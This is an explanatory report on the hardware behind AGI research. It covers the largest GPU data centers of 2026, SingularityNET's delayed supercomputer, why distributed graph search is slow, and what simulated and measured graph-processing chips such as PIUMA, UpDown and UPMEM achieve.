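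All this works because the software can schedule, before a step begins, which numbers each GPU will need and when. The GPUs get nearly equal shares of the work and exchange a few large messages. Mixtures of experts divide the work less evenly, but developers still train them on large clusters. CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, reports that it completed a standard training test for one such model, DeepSeek-V3, in 2.02 minutes on 8,192 GPUs. The test covers only a small part of the training. Even at their peak speed with 4-bit numbers, those GPUs could do less than 1% of the full run's arithmetic in two minutes.

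Adding chips eventually stops speeding up training. DeepSeek trained the full model on 2,048 GPUs in about 54 days, using up to 63 million tokens per step. A cluster equal to 1.5 million H100s could in theory finish in under two hours. But each H100's worth of hardware would get only about 42 tokens per step, and the GPUs would spend nearly all their time exchanging gradients. Larger batches would give each GPU more work, but beyond a certain size, extra text barely improves the direction of each step. Developers therefore use bigger clusters mainly to train bigger models on more data, or to run many experiments at once.

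### The largest clusters in 2026

Clusters of that size now exist. Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1,475,000 H100s and can supply 1,246 megawatts to its computing hardware. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

The ranking changes quickly. Colossus 2 led in September with an estimated 946 megawatts. By early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked it behind a 1,037-megawatt site in New Carlisle that Amazon runs for Anthropic. That gap is too small to show reliably which site is larger, because about a fifth of Epoch's power estimates are likely to be off by more than a factor of 1.4.

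A data center can also split its chips among many separate jobs. Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceXAI all use Colossus 2, so the largest single training run there may use far fewer chips than the site contains.

According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power in one data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The total computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that it has risen about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but Epoch AI notes that this could be a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips appear in the sales figures.

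### Power, memory, money and time

Electricity is the most visible limit. The 99 sites that Epoch tracks can together draw 20.4 billion watts, including cooling and other overheads, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 billion. Connecting a large site to the grid can take years, so some builders generate their own electricity. The owners of Colossus 2 installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) suggests they may have done so because approval was faster there.

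Memory is scarce too. The roughly 440,000 GPUs in Colossus 2 in June 2026 needed about 110 million gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the world's supply, and a new memory factory takes years to build. The same companies make most ordinary memory, so a graph project that uses no GPUs still competes with AI data centers for memory, its main component.

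At that stage, Colossus 2 had cost an estimated $35.8 billion. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so they would have to borrow more or draw on their cash reserves. But Epoch's August study of Anthropic's expansion concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for the leading developers.

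Construction has been quick. Workers began clearing land for Colossus 2 in February 2025, next to an existing building, and about 110,000 GPUs were running there by October. Epoch finds that the largest sites generally go from empty land to operation in under two years. A shortage of buildings could therefore delay a well-funded developer by a year or two, but hardly by decades. The same growth makes it harder for small AGI projects to keep up.

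### SingularityNET's supercomputer

SingularityNET tried to build its own server farm. In July 2024 it announced a $53 million investment in computing for AGI, half of it for an initial phase. Data Center Dynamics reported that the money would pay for what SingularityNET called the world's first modular supercomputer for decentralised AGI research. Ecoblox, a Dubai company, would supply shipping-container data centers to house it, which SingularityNET could place around the world and move when necessary.

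SingularityNET's plan combined Nvidia's L40S, H200 and GB200 systems, AMD's Instinct GPUs and Genoa CPUs, and servers with Tenstorrent's Wormhole AI processors. Jim Keller, Tenstorrent's chief executive, called his company's mix of processors a "perfect fit" for the project. Mixing different kinds of chip suits a group that wants to try many algorithms, but programmers have to prepare software for each kind, and a job that runs on all of them at once may have to wait for the slowest.

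In *New supercomputing network could lead to AGI, scientists hope*, Goertzel told Live Science that the hardware was "purpose-built to implement OpenCog Hyperon and its AGI ecosystem environment". He expected his team's methods to use somewhat less data, processing and energy than standard neural networks but still require a supercomputer. The company also planned to use the hardware for neural networks and language models, and to sell access through digital tokens. It said the first machine would start to come online in September 2024 and work would finish by the end of the year or in early 2025, depending on suppliers.

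The next confirmed step came on September 30, 2025, when Conapto (2025), a Swedish data-center operator, announced an agreement to host GPUs for the cloud company CUDO in support of SingularityNET's expansion. The GPUs were Nvidia H200s and L40Ss in Stockholm, intended for inference, which means running trained models. The cluster was working by December 2, according to SiliconANGLE's *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance members launch first cloud GPU cluster* (2025).

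Singularity Compute (2025), SingularityNET's for-profit infrastructure arm, described the Swedish cluster as its "first deployment". Customers can rent the GPUs or pay to use models that run on them. The company did not give the number of chips, and it did not mention containers, AMD or Tenstorrent hardware, or Hyperon in its announcement. If this was the first deployment, the container supercomputer missed its early-2025 date by most of a year, at least under the company that runs the group's hardware. It remains unconfirmed whether any container went into service or Hyperon has run at scale on the machines the $53 million was meant to buy.

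Even the full plan would have been small compared with the leading clusters. An Ecoblox container designed for work that doesn't need Nvidia's fast links between GPUs can hold up to 192 H100s. At Colossus 2's cost of about $32,000 per H100 equivalent, including the building and power equipment, $53 million would buy about 1,650, though a small buyer would probably get fewer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives the figure for mid-2024, when SingularityNET announced its plan.

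| Hardware | H100 equivalents | Number of full containers |
|---|---|---|
| One Ecoblox container | 192 | 1 |
| What $53 million buys at Colossus 2's cost | 1,650 | 9 |
| Leading data centers, mid-2024 | 100,000 | 520 |
| Colossus 2, late 2026 | 1,475,000 | 7,700 |

Hyperon may not need to match Colossus 2, since MORK's developers are aiming for a billion atoms on a single workstation. A few well-connected machines would be enough to test whether Hyperon becomes more capable with scale. The delay is therefore weak evidence about whether server farms can help such designs. SingularityNET has published no result that would settle the question.

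### Why graphs divide badly

If software spreads the items of a graph at random over P machines, the two ends of a link have a 1/P chance of landing on the same machine, so 1 − 1/P of the links cross the network. That is half the links for two machines, 90% for ten and 99% for a hundred. The share is higher for hypergraphs, because a link that joins three items stays on one machine only if all three land there. With two machines, only a quarter of three-item links do.

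A network crossing takes much longer than a fetch from local memory. If each step of a search depends on the one before, the total time is:

**time = steps × [local fetch + (1 − 1/P) × network round trip]**

The table applies this to a search of 1,000 dependent steps, assuming a local fetch takes 100 nanoseconds. The round-trip times are typical values and vary a good deal in practice.

| Where the graph is | Network round trip | Time for 1,000 steps | Compared with one machine |
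|---|---|---|---|
| One machine | none | 0.1 milliseconds | 1 |
| 100 machines on a fast cluster network | 2 microseconds | 2.1 milliseconds | 21 times as long |
| 100 machines on an ordinary data-center network | 50 microseconds | 50 milliseconds | about 500 times |
| 100 home computers on the internet | 50 milliseconds | 50 seconds | about 500,000 times |

A single chain of reasoning runs slower on a bigger server farm. Most of the slowdown comes from adding the second machine, since two machines on the fast network take 11 times as long as one. A faster processor in each machine would not help, because the machines spend nearly all their time waiting for messages.

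Developers may still have to divide a graph because it is too large for one machine's memory, or choose to because a cluster can run many searches at once. But random placement also wastes much of the cluster's capacity for parallel searches. A network port that carries 50 billion bytes per second can send about 780 million 64-byte messages per second, while a server CPU's memory can supply about 9 billion scattered links per second. If almost every step needs a message, a hundred machines together follow only about nine times as many links per second as one machine.

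### Placement, copying and many queries at once

Engineers can speed up the search by putting linked items on the same machine, which is called partitioning. If only 5% of steps cross the fast network, the 1,000-step search takes 0.2 milliseconds, twice as long as on one machine. Partitioning works well for road maps, where most links join nearby places, but badly for graphs in which a few items link to almost everything. In an Atomspace full of facts about people, `Human` would be such an item, and most of its links would lead to other machines wherever the software put it.

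A good division of atoms among machines is also hard to find and may not last. Hyperon adds and removes atoms as it reasons, and a layout that works well for questions about biology may work badly for questions about law. If one machine holds all the atoms the system is currently using, the other 99 sit idle. Moving atoms to spread the load uses some of the network capacity that partitioning was supposed to save.

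Software can also copy popular items to every machine, so that a search finds them locally. Memory limits how much can be copied. If a cluster of 100 machines copies the most popular 1% of a graph to all of them, the total storage nearly doubles. Every change to a copied item also has to reach all 100 machines, and until it does, some will use an old version. Copying therefore works better for settled facts than for the importance values that Hyperon keeps adjusting.

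Running many queries at once lets a machine do useful work while it waits for the network. On the fast network, a step takes about 2.1 microseconds instead of 0.1, so a machine running 21 times as many searches can follow as many links per second as before, if the network can carry the messages. No individual search finishes sooner. This works for a system that explores thousands of possible inferences in parallel and keeps the best, but it doesn't help when the system needs one conclusion before it can choose the next question.

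Programmers can reduce the delay further by moving the search to the data. A machine sends its partly finished query to the machine that holds the atom it needs, and that machine continues the search. Each crossing then takes one trip across the network instead of the two needed to request an atom and receive it. This method suits pattern matching as long as the partial results are small, and Nvidia used a version of it to set a record.

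### The Graph500 record

Graph500 ranks computers by how fast they search very large graphs. Its main test is a breadth-first search, which spreads from one node to everything within reach, one round of neighbours at a time. The program repeats this from 64 starting points and must produce a valid tree showing how it reached each node. SPEC, an organisation that publishes computer benchmarks, has a version of the test called *854.graph500 s*, which checks among other things that each node appears only once in the tree.

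NVIDIA came first in the November 2025 ranking with 410 trillion TEPS, using 8,192 H100s in a CoreWeave data center in Dallas. The graph had 2.2 trillion nodes and 35 trillion links, which matches the benchmark's rule of about 16 links per node. At NVIDIA's speed, one search took less than a tenth of a second.

The previous leader was Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer built from CPUs. It reached 204 trillion TEPS on 152,064 nodes (separate computers), according to an earlier Graph500 list. Nvidia's cluster was twice as fast with just over 1,000 nodes, less than a hundredth as many. However, Fugaku's graph was four times as large, which makes the comparison slightly unfair to Fugaku. On the same list, an earlier run on H100s in Dallas reached 127 trillion TEPS with 512 nodes. If each node had the usual eight GPUs, the record run was about 60% faster per GPU with the same chip, so most of that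 gain presumably came from software.

According to Nvidia, older programs for large clusters already sent small messages to wherever the data was and grouped them to use the network efficiently, but CPUs managed the messages with a few hundred threads. Nvidia's software let hundreds of thousands of GPU threads send messages at once, straight from the GPU to the network card. Nvidia estimates that this gave three times as much performance per dollar as a comparable system in the top ten.

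The record is strong evidence that GPU clusters can handle graphs. NVIDIA acknowledges that, until recently, CPUs did the largest graph jobs. Now the same machines that train language models do at least one of those jobs better.

But a TEPS score also counts links the machine never follows. Each GPU in the record run scored 50 billion TEPS. If it had the usual network port of 50 billion bytes per second, it could send only one byte per link, yet identifying one node among 2.2 trillion takes more than five bytes. The program evidently avoided sending a message for most links. Leading programs commonly do this by reversing the search once they have reached many nodes. They check the neighbours of each unreached node until they find one already in the tree, then skip that node's remaining links, which still count toward the score.

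The effect is clear in a much smaller machine on the earlier list, a single Chinese computer with 64 CPU cores. It scored 1.8 trillion TEPS, about 200 times as many scattered links as a good server CPU can fetch from memory per second. Its graph had only 67 million nodes, so the record of which ones it had visited took up about 8 million bytes and fit in a cache. Graph500 TEPS scores therefore overstate computers' performance when researchers compare them with brains, which can't skip signals in this way.

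Hyperon's work differs from the benchmark in several respects:

- A breadth-first search of this kind of graph usually takes fewer than ten rounds, with billions of independent steps in the larger ones. A chain of inference may need hundreds of rounds with little to do in each.
- The benchmark program needs one route to each node, so it can stop at the first. A pattern matcher often has to find every match.
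- Graph500's nodes are plain numbers. MeTTa has to compare nested expressions and keep the values of their blanks consistent across machines.
- The test graph never changes, while a Hyperon program rewrites the graph as it searches.

Some parts of Hyperon are closer to the benchmark. Spreading importance from each atom to its neighbours and mining a stable graph for common patterns both involve passing over much of the graph, and GPU clusters might do both well. For the rest, the useful experiment would run the same MeTTa queries on one machine and then on a cluster, and measure both the time per query and the queries answered per second.

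### Computers scattered across the internet

Volunteer projects can assemble a lot of computing power without a data center. In spring 2020, the owners of home computers gave Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move, more than a million trillion operations per second, more than any supercomputer of the time could perform. Each computer downloaded a piece of a simulation, worked on it alone for hours and sent back the result, so a delay of 50 milliseconds made no difference.

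Connection speed matters a great deal in ordinary neural-network training. Each training step of the 8-billion-weight model takes 2.7 seconds of computing, but a home connection that uploads 100 million bits per second would need 43 minutes to send the 32 billion bytes exchanged at each step. Researchers reduce this delay by letting each site train alone for a while before it shares its changes. If the sites share changes every 500 steps and compress the data to a quarter of its size, they spend about two-thirds of their time computing. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a related method to train a model with 10 billion weights across three continents, though on data-center GPUs with much better connections than a home has.

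A search of a shared graph can't delay its messages in the same way, because each step depends on the answer to the previous one. Over the internet, its 1,000 steps would take most of a minute. Each site could instead keep its own graph and exchange only conclusions with the others, which would suit a society of semi-independent agents like Goertzel's old Webmind system.

SingularityNET's decentralised network works roughly this way. Its members offer separate AI services that call each other when needed, and the delay matters little for a single request and reply. But cognitive synergy requires the parts of an AGI to share partial results far more often, so the Atomspace would still have to run mostly within one data center.

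## How does a graph-processing chip work, and how much faster is it?

A graph-processing chip has many simple processors that fetch small pieces of data and do other work while they wait for more. In simulations, such chips run graph programs about three to a few hundred times as fast as server CPUs. The gains on working hardware are smaller, and nearly all the tests use graphs that don't change.

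### The Connection Machine

AI researchers in the 1970s often stored knowledge in semantic networks, graphs whose nodes stand for concepts and whose links stand for relations between them. In *The Connection Machine*, a memo from MIT's AI laboratory, Hillis (1981) complained that programs using these networks "become slow as they become smart", because a bigger network often takes longer to search. AI programs of the time used a few hundred facts and took minutes to make decisions they needed to make in seconds. With a few million facts, they would have taken years.

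To solve this, Hillis proposed giving every small piece of memory its own processor. He didn't expect a faster processor to be enough. A signal needs about a nanosecond to cross a machine six inches wide, and even a processor that completed a step every nanosecond would have been less than 100 times as fast as those of 1981. Most of a computer's silicon was memory, and nearly all of that memory sat idle at any given moment.

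His design had a million cells. Each had a very simple processor and about 150 bits of memory, which held the addresses of a few other cells and some marker bits. The processor looked up its response to each message in a table of rules. The wires were short, so messages passed from cell to cell. A cell that received a message addressed "up two and over five" could pass it to the cell above, readdressed "up one and over five". Any cell could therefore connect to any other without a direct wire between them, and the connections could copy the structure of whatever graph the user loaded.

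A cell could hold only three lasting connections, but a node like `Human` may have thousands of links. Hillis built such a node from a balanced tree of cells. A node with 1,000 links needs 999 cells, but the tree has only about ten levels, so a message from the top reaches every link in about ten steps.

One of his example queries finds everything red in a network that records the colours of things and which things are kinds of other things:

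1. The node for red sends a message backwards along all its colour links. `Apple` receives it and sets a bit that means "red".
2. The nodes for all other colours do the same with a different bit. `Granny Smith`, which has its own link to green, sets a bit that means "not red".
3. Every red node sends a message to the nodes that are kinds of it. `Crab apple` sets its red bit, and `Granny Smith` does not, because it has the other bit.
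4. The last step repeats until no more nodes turn red.

The number of rounds depends on the number of levels in the hierarchy of kinds, and hardly at all on how many facts the machine holds. A conventional processor has to visit the nodes one after another.

Hillis considered the routing network the hardest part to build. He planned to put 64 cells on each chip with one shared router, so a million cells would need 16,384 chips, arranged in a 128-by-128 grid. If opposite edges of the grid are joined, the longest route takes 128 steps. He found a way to fold the layout and add wires so that each fold halves the longest route but doubles the wiring density. Parts available in 1981 allowed two folds, which would cut the longest route to about 32 steps.

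All this was a plan. Hillis had only simulated parts of the machine and made a working routing chip.

### How modern graph processors work

Most later designs use thousands of small cores, rather than a processor for every node, and try to keep the memory busy. Two of the best documented are Intel's PIUMA (Aananthakrishnan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020, *PIUMA*) and the University of Chicago's UpDown (Rajasukumar, Su and colleagues, 2024, *UpDown*).

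Both designs run many threads on each core, so when one thread is waiting for data from memory, the core can switch to another. A PIUMA core has 66 threads, two of which are much faster than the rest and handle work that can't run in parallel. UpDown also lets a single thread send hundreds of memory requests before it pauses. When the data arrives, the hardware restarts the right thread in one clock cycle, while an ordinary core takes hundreds or thousands of cycles to schedule a thread.

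Graph-processing chips also fetch less data at a time. A CPU fetches memory in 64-byte blocks, but *The First Direct Mesh-to-Mesh Photonic Fabric* (Howard, 2023) reports that graph programs used eight bytes or fewer from over 80% of these blocks. PIUMA can fetch just eight bytes, so the same memory bandwidth can deliver up to eight times as many useful items.

Intel measured the effect by simulating one common task, multiplying a sparse matrix (a table of mostly zeros) by a list of numbers. This amounts to passing a number along every link of a graph. Small fetches and many threads made PIUMA ten times as fast as a Xeon server. Caching only the data the program reads in order raised this to 20 times, and a separate unit that collects scattered items raised it to 29 times. Caching everything made the program slower than the basic version, because unused bytes filled the memory channels.

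Another technique is to give all the chips in a system one address space. On an ordinary cluster, a program must send a message to get data from another machine. On PIUMA or UpDown, a core reads distant memory with the same instruction it uses for nearby memory, so programmers don't have to divide the graph carefully.

A graph supercomputer speeds up large numbers of searches, but a single chain of reasoning can still take longer on it than on one ordinary machine, because data has to travel between chips. In *UpDown*, a later paper about a whole supercomputer of these chips, Chien, Colley and colleagues (2026) expect a fetch from another node (a chip with its own memory) to take about 1,400 clock cycles, or 0.7 microseconds. A search of 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before, would then take 0.7 milliseconds. That is a third of the time it takes on a fast cluster, but seven times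 as long as on one ordinary machine with enough memory for the whole graph.

PIUMA can perform some operations at the memory itself. To add one to a counter, an ordinary core locks the counter, fetches it, changes it and writes it back. A PIUMA core instead sends the instruction to the controller of the memory that holds the counter, and the controller does the addition. This helps most when thousands of threads update the same item. An earlier design, Emu, moves the whole thread to the data. Moving a thread takes about 200 bytes of traffic, so it is worthwhile only if the thread then reads at least 25 eight-byte items there.

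Graph-processing chips need a fast network between them because a link in the graph can lead to data on any chip. In PIUMA's design, the bandwidth between chips is higher than the bandwidth between a chip and its own memory. In UpDown's, it is nearly half the memory bandwidth, compared with a tenth or a hundredth in many supercomputers. Such networks use a lot of power. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Demos 8-Core, 528-Thread PIUMA Chip with 1 TB/s Silicon Photonics*, optical links use about 60% of the PIUMA chip's 75 watts.

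### HIVE's thousandfold target

PIUMA came out of HIVE, a program that the US military research agency DARPA started in 2017. DARPA wanted a thousandfold improvement in performance per watt on very large graphs by the end of 2022. The Next Platform (2023) reports that DARPA chose Intel to make the processor, and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Amazon to create and host a test graph with a trillion links.

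In 2020, Intel estimated how much faster one PIUMA node would run 13 programs than a four-processor Xeon server with 72 cores. It expected the two to use about the same power, so each speedup is also a gain in performance per watt.

| Program | Estimated speedup, one node | Estimated speedup, 16 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 279 | 2,606 |
| Sparse matrix times sparse list | 111 | 1,387 |
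| Graph search | 34 | 544 |
| Sparse matrix times full list | 29 | 467 |
| Breadth-first search | 7.5 | 117 |
| GraphSAGE, a neural network for graphs | 3.1 | 46 |

The median of the 13 speedups is 29, and even the best is less than a third of DARPA's target. The 16-node figures are closer to the target, but 16 nodes also use 16 times as much power. PIUMA does best on random walks because they consist almost entirely of following links, and it speeds up programs with more arithmetic less.

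These figures are estimates, not measurements of a chip. Intel's simulator could handle only a few dozen of the 256 blocks in a PIUMA node, so Aananthakrishnan and colleagues used a formula to extrapolate to the full node. They give the graph's size only for the test that showed a 29-fold speedup, which used an artificial graph with about a billion vertices.

They also left out GPUs because GPUs had too little memory for graphs of many terabytes. That was a fair reason in 2020, but Nvidia's Graph500 record shows that it no longer holds.

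Howard presented the finished chip in August 2023, eight months after DARPA's deadline. It has eight cores, 528 threads and 32 gigabytes of memory. Intel had built two boards with one chip each and joined them with optical fibre. A message took about 120 nanoseconds to get from one chip to the other, and each fibre carried 16 billion bytes per second in each direction, half the rate Intel had designed it for. These measurements show that the chip and its links work, but they don't confirm the speedups.

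The specifications allow a rough comparison with the B200 GPU. Intel planned to put 16 chips in a tray that would draw 1,200 watts, a little more than one B200, and have nearly three times as much memory. If each core's memory channel is as wide as an ordinary memory module's, the tray could fetch about 560 billion scattered items per second, compared with 250 billion for the B200. That is about twice the B200's performance per watt on scattered fetches, which is useful but far less than a thousandfold gain. The Intel chip would achieve this with an older manufacturing process.

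It is unclear whether Intel ever built a larger PIUMA machine. Aananthakrishnan, Abedin and colleagues (2023) described the design again in the magazine *IEEE Micro* a month after Howard's talk. By then Intel had also joined AGILE, a newer program run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. ExecutiveGov's *IARPA Selects Teams for AGILE Predictive Data Analysis Program* lists Intel's federal subsidiary among six teams, along with AMD, Qualcomm and the University of Chicago.

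AGILE's speed target is less ambitious. IARPA (2022) asked for machines that solve problems with ten times as much data, 10 to 100 times faster. But the program focuses on graphs that change over time, which is a more ambitious goal. The teams deliver only detailed designs, and IARPA's *AGILE BAA Release* leaves prototypes to a possible later program.

### Results from other designs

UpDown is the Chicago team's entry in AGILE. One node has 2,048 small cores and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. In simulations by Rajasukumar and colleagues, it was 116 times as fast as 20 CPU threads at finding small patterns such as triangles, and 195 times as fast at ranking and breadth-first search.

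Much of that advantage comes from having so many cores. When Chien and colleagues also compared the node with a chip of similar size that had 8,192 simple cores and none of UpDown's special features, UpDown was only 3.1 times as fast. But the 2,048 cores and their local memory would add only about 8% to the area and power of a large Intel server processor, so a CPU maker could adopt them without designing a separate graph computer.

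In a simulation by Chien and colleagues, a supercomputer with 16,384 of these nodes ran a breadth-first search at 279 trillion TEPS. That is faster than Fugaku, which they compare it with, but slower than Nvidia's record-setting cluster of H100s. The cluster's GPUs are rated at a combined 5.7 megawatts, while *Fine-Grained Parallel Graph Algorithms Can Be Both Fast and Scalable* (2025) puts the full UpDown system's maximum at 9.4 megawatts. The comparison is somewhat unfair to UpDown, because its simple program follows links that record-setting programs skip but still count toward their speed. Even so, an existing GPU cluster is a much harder competitor for graph chips than the CPUs that most of these papers compare them with.

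Results from real hardware are rarer. UPMEM sells memory modules with small built-in processors, a design close to Hillis's idea. Each processor sits beside 64 megabytes of memory, and a system has up to 2,560 processors. In *ALPHA-PIM*, Barkhordar, Tabatabaeian and colleagues (2026) ran three graph programs on this hardware and compared it with an Intel i7-1265U, a processor for thin laptops. The UPMEM system was 2.6 times as fast at breadth-first search, 10.4 times as fast at finding shortest paths, and 1.7 times as fast at a form of ranking.

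The searching itself was 10.2 times as fast for breadth-first search, so the modules evidently spent about three-quarters of the total time on other work. UPMEM puts processors in the memory but leaves out the routing network, the part that Hillis found hardest, so the processors can't send messages to each other. After every round, the host CPU has to collect their results, merge them and send out the input for the next round.

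Putting processors in memory does not always make graph processing faster, even in simulation. *PIMMiner* (2023) compared 128 simulated memory processors with a 96-thread CPU that had about the same arithmetic speed. The task was to find groups of four nodes that all link to each other. Before any tuning, the memory processors were 1.4 to 7.9 times as fast as the CPU on four small graphs and slower on two other graphs.

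The table brings these results together. Speedups apply to the whole task.

| Design and source | Task | Baseline | Speedup | Graph size | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIUMA, Aananthakrishnan and colleagues | Sparse matrix times list | 72-core Xeon server | 29 | About 1 billion nodes | Simulated and extrapolated |
| UpDown node, Rajasukumar and colleagues | Finding small patterns | 20 CPU threads | 116 | Up to 35 million links | Simulated |
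| 512 UpDown nodes, Chien and colleagues | Ranking nodes | Perlmutter supercomputer, adjusted for power | 3,000 | 14 million nodes | Simulated |
| UPMEM, Barkhordar and colleagues | Search, shortest paths, ranking | Laptop CPU | 2.6, 10.4, 1.7 | At most about 160 gigabytes | Measured |
| Memory processors, *PIMMiner* | Finding groups of four | 96-thread CPU | Below 1 to 7.9 | Up to millions of links | Simulated |

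The largest speedup, 3,000 times, partly reflects how poorly ordinary supercomputers perform when a small graph is spread over many nodes. The gain over one well-used machine is likely to be smaller.

None of these programs does quite what a store of knowledge needs. In 2024, Besta and colleagues called the effect of special hardware on knowledge graphs "relatively unexplored". Much of the GPU work in their review is about training numerical representations of the graph, as in DGL-KE. The work closest to Hyperon's pattern mining is the search for rules such as "all airports are domestic or international", where GPUs can speed up proposing candidate rules and counting the facts that support each one.

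### What hypergraphs add

In an ordinary graph, every link can take up the same amount of space, for example two eight-byte addresses, so the processor can calculate where the thousandth link is without looking anything up. A hypergraph's links vary in length: "Ann gave Bob a book" has three members, while a link for everyone who attended a concert might have 20,000. The processor therefore needs an extra fetch to find where a link starts and how long it is before it can read the link. Long links also leave some threads with far more work than others.

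Graph processors are fairly well suited to this. A single UpDown instruction can request one to eight items of eight bytes each, so it can read most short links without fetching unneeded bytes. Hypergraph links also often overlap, which can reduce fetching. If ten links all include Ann and Bob, a chip that processes those links one after another has to fetch Ann and Bob only once. *Hardware-Accelerated Hypergraph Processing with Chain-Driven Scheduling* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) presents an accelerator designed around ordering the work this way.

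Variables are a more serious difficulty, as Hillis noticed in 1981 while considering a family tree stored as a graph. A machine can use marker bits to find all of John's ancestors, but not to find every man who is his own father. A bit records that a message has reached a node, but not where the message came from. In MeTTa's notation the query is `(father $x $x)`, and the machine has to store a separate value of `$x` for each man.

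Hillis therefore gave each node room for a few addresses as well as bits. An address in a million-cell machine takes 20 bits, as much memory as 20 markers. The number of partly finished matches can also grow rapidly when there are several variables. If 1,000 people could be the giver and 1,000 objects could be the gift, there may be a million combinations to check. Hillis accepted that the worst case includes every combination. A million processors can check a million combinations quickly, but a third variable with 1,000 possible values would give each processor 1,000 times as much work.

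Matching is even harder in MeTTa, because its stored expressions can also contain variables. The benchmarks in the table only involve counting fixed shapes, visiting nodes or passing numbers along links, so a fast score on them is weak evidence of speed at this kind of matching.

Better algorithms can help as much as chips. Older software for finding patterns in hypergraphs matches one node at a time and only later checks whether the links fit. *HGMatch* (2023) matches a whole link at a time. For the pattern `(gave $x Bob $y)`, choosing a link determines both the giver and the gift, so the software never considers pairs that don't appear together in a link. This made searches orders of magnitude faster on average, using a single thread of an ordinary CPU.

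### What happens when the graph changes?

Some of the speedups in the table depend on the graph staying the same, but Hyperon's graph changes. Before a test begins, researchers often rearrange the graph to suit the machine. Chien and colleagues split every node with more than 1,024 links into smaller ones, so that no core gets too much work. *PIMMiner* first sorts the nodes by their number of links. Barkhordar and colleagues don't count the time needed to load the graph into the memory modules, because a user would normally load it once and search it many times.

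That is reasonable for a fixed graph. But suppose a chip searches 30 times as fast as a CPU, and each major change to the graph requires a rearrangement that takes as long as one search on the CPU, which itself needs no rearrangement. With *k* searches between rearrangements, the overall speedup is:

**speedup = k / (1 + k/30)**

With 100 searches between changes to the graph, the chip is still 23 times as fast as the CPU. With ten, it is 7.5 times as fast, and with one, it is slightly slower. A system that rewrites part of its graph after nearly every search would have to update the layout incrementally instead.

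The most compact way to store a graph puts all its links into one long list, which makes bit-by-bit updates slow because adding a link near the start means moving everything after it. Software can leave gaps for new links, but then each memory fetch brings in more empty space. Storing changing hypergraphs well is still a research topic. *ESCHER* (2025) proposes a new representation for them and applies it to counting groups of three.

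Searching and changing the graph at the same time can also produce wrong answers, because one thread may follow a link that another is deleting. The machine can lock the affected atoms, which makes other threads wait, or keep the old version until every search using it has finished, which takes more memory. PIUMA leaves part of this problem to the programmer. Its caches don't automatically reflect changes made by other cores, so a program has to clear them or avoid caching anything that might change. In Intel's test, selective caching accounted for a factor of two in speed.

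Small fetches, fast switching between threads and a shared address space work equally well on a changing graph, because they don't depend on how the graph is arranged. Operations at the memory may even be more useful there, because they let many threads update the same item safely. They would suit ECAN, which constantly adjusts the importance of atoms without having to move any links.

Hillis also planned a way to add links between cells. To find a new neighbour, a cell would send out a wave of messages until a free cell responded, then a second wave, twice as fast, to catch up with the first and cancel it. Many cells could do this at once. But over time, closely related items could end up far apart, and Hillis had only a rough idea of how they might swap places.

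The best evidence about changing graphs comes from a simulated test of UpDown, in which 64 nodes read and stored 278 billion records per second while building a graph, 1,035 times as many as a 20-core CPU. Each node was about 16 times as fast as the CPU, or less if one counts the extra nodes that held the results. The test only added data and did not search it.

A second test by Chien and colleagues is closer to what Hyperon does. Records arrived one at a time, and after each one the machine checked whether the new record completed any of eight three-part patterns. The time per record rose linearly with the size of the graph. Using more cores reduced the delay, but some had to be left idle so that the machine could respond quickly. Hyperon's patterns can have many more than three parts, and its searches also delete and replace what they find. The speedups on fixed graphs are therefore better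 read as an upper limit for that kind of work.

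## What is the proposed "AGI board", and what has come of it?

The AGI board is a plan to put two specialised chips on one circuit board. One would search graphs, and the other would compute with hypervectors. A hypervector is a list of thousands of numbers that together represent a symbol or a structure. SingularityNET and Simuli, a small chip company, announced the plan in spring 2023. Neither appears to have released a prototype, a benchmark or a product since.

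Silicon Semiconductor's *SingularityNET and Simuli.ai partner* describes the partners' plan to develop a Metagraph Pattern Matching Chip, with circuits for breadth-first and depth-first search, and combine it with Simuli's existing hypervector chip to make the board. TrueAGI, a SingularityNET spin-off, would then use the board to sell "AGI-as-a-service" to companies.

### Two ways to search a graph

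Consider a graph of six nodes with these links:

- `Plato` links to `Human` and `Athenian`.
- `Human` links to `Mortal` and `Mammal`.
- `Athenian` links to `Greek`.
- `Greek` links to `Human`.

A breadth-first search from `Plato` visits everything one link away, then everything two links away. A depth-first search follows one path until it runs out of new nodes, then goes back to the last fork and tries another branch.

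| Order of visit | Breadth-first | Depth-first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `Plato` | `Plato` |
| 2 | `Human` | `Human` |
| 3 | `Athenian` | `Mortal` |
| 4 | `Mortal` | `Mammal` |
| 5 | `Mammal` | `Athenian` |
| 6 | `Greek` | `Greek` |

Both searches mark the nodes they visit, so neither goes back to `Human` when it reaches the link from `Greek`. Breadth-first search keeps waiting nodes in a queue and visits the oldest next, while depth-first search visits the newest next.

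That small difference has large effects on hardware. If every node links to ten new ones, a breadth-first search has a million nodes in its queue six links from the start. Storing them takes a lot of memory, but thousands of processors can work on them at once. A depth-first search has to store only a few dozen nodes at the same distance, but it makes little use of parallel processors because each step depends on the one before.

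In Hyperon, breadth-first search would suit pattern mining and ECAN's spreading of importance, which both cover large parts of the graph. Depth-first search would suit a chain of reasoning. In one example from Goertzel and colleagues, the rules are that frogs are green and that anything that croaks and eats flies is a frog. Suppose the Atomspace records that Sam and Fritz both croak but that only Fritz eats flies. To find something green, a depth-first search might try Sam, find no record that he eats flies, then go back and try Fritz. It needs to store only one trial value for `$x` at a time, rather than every partly finished match.

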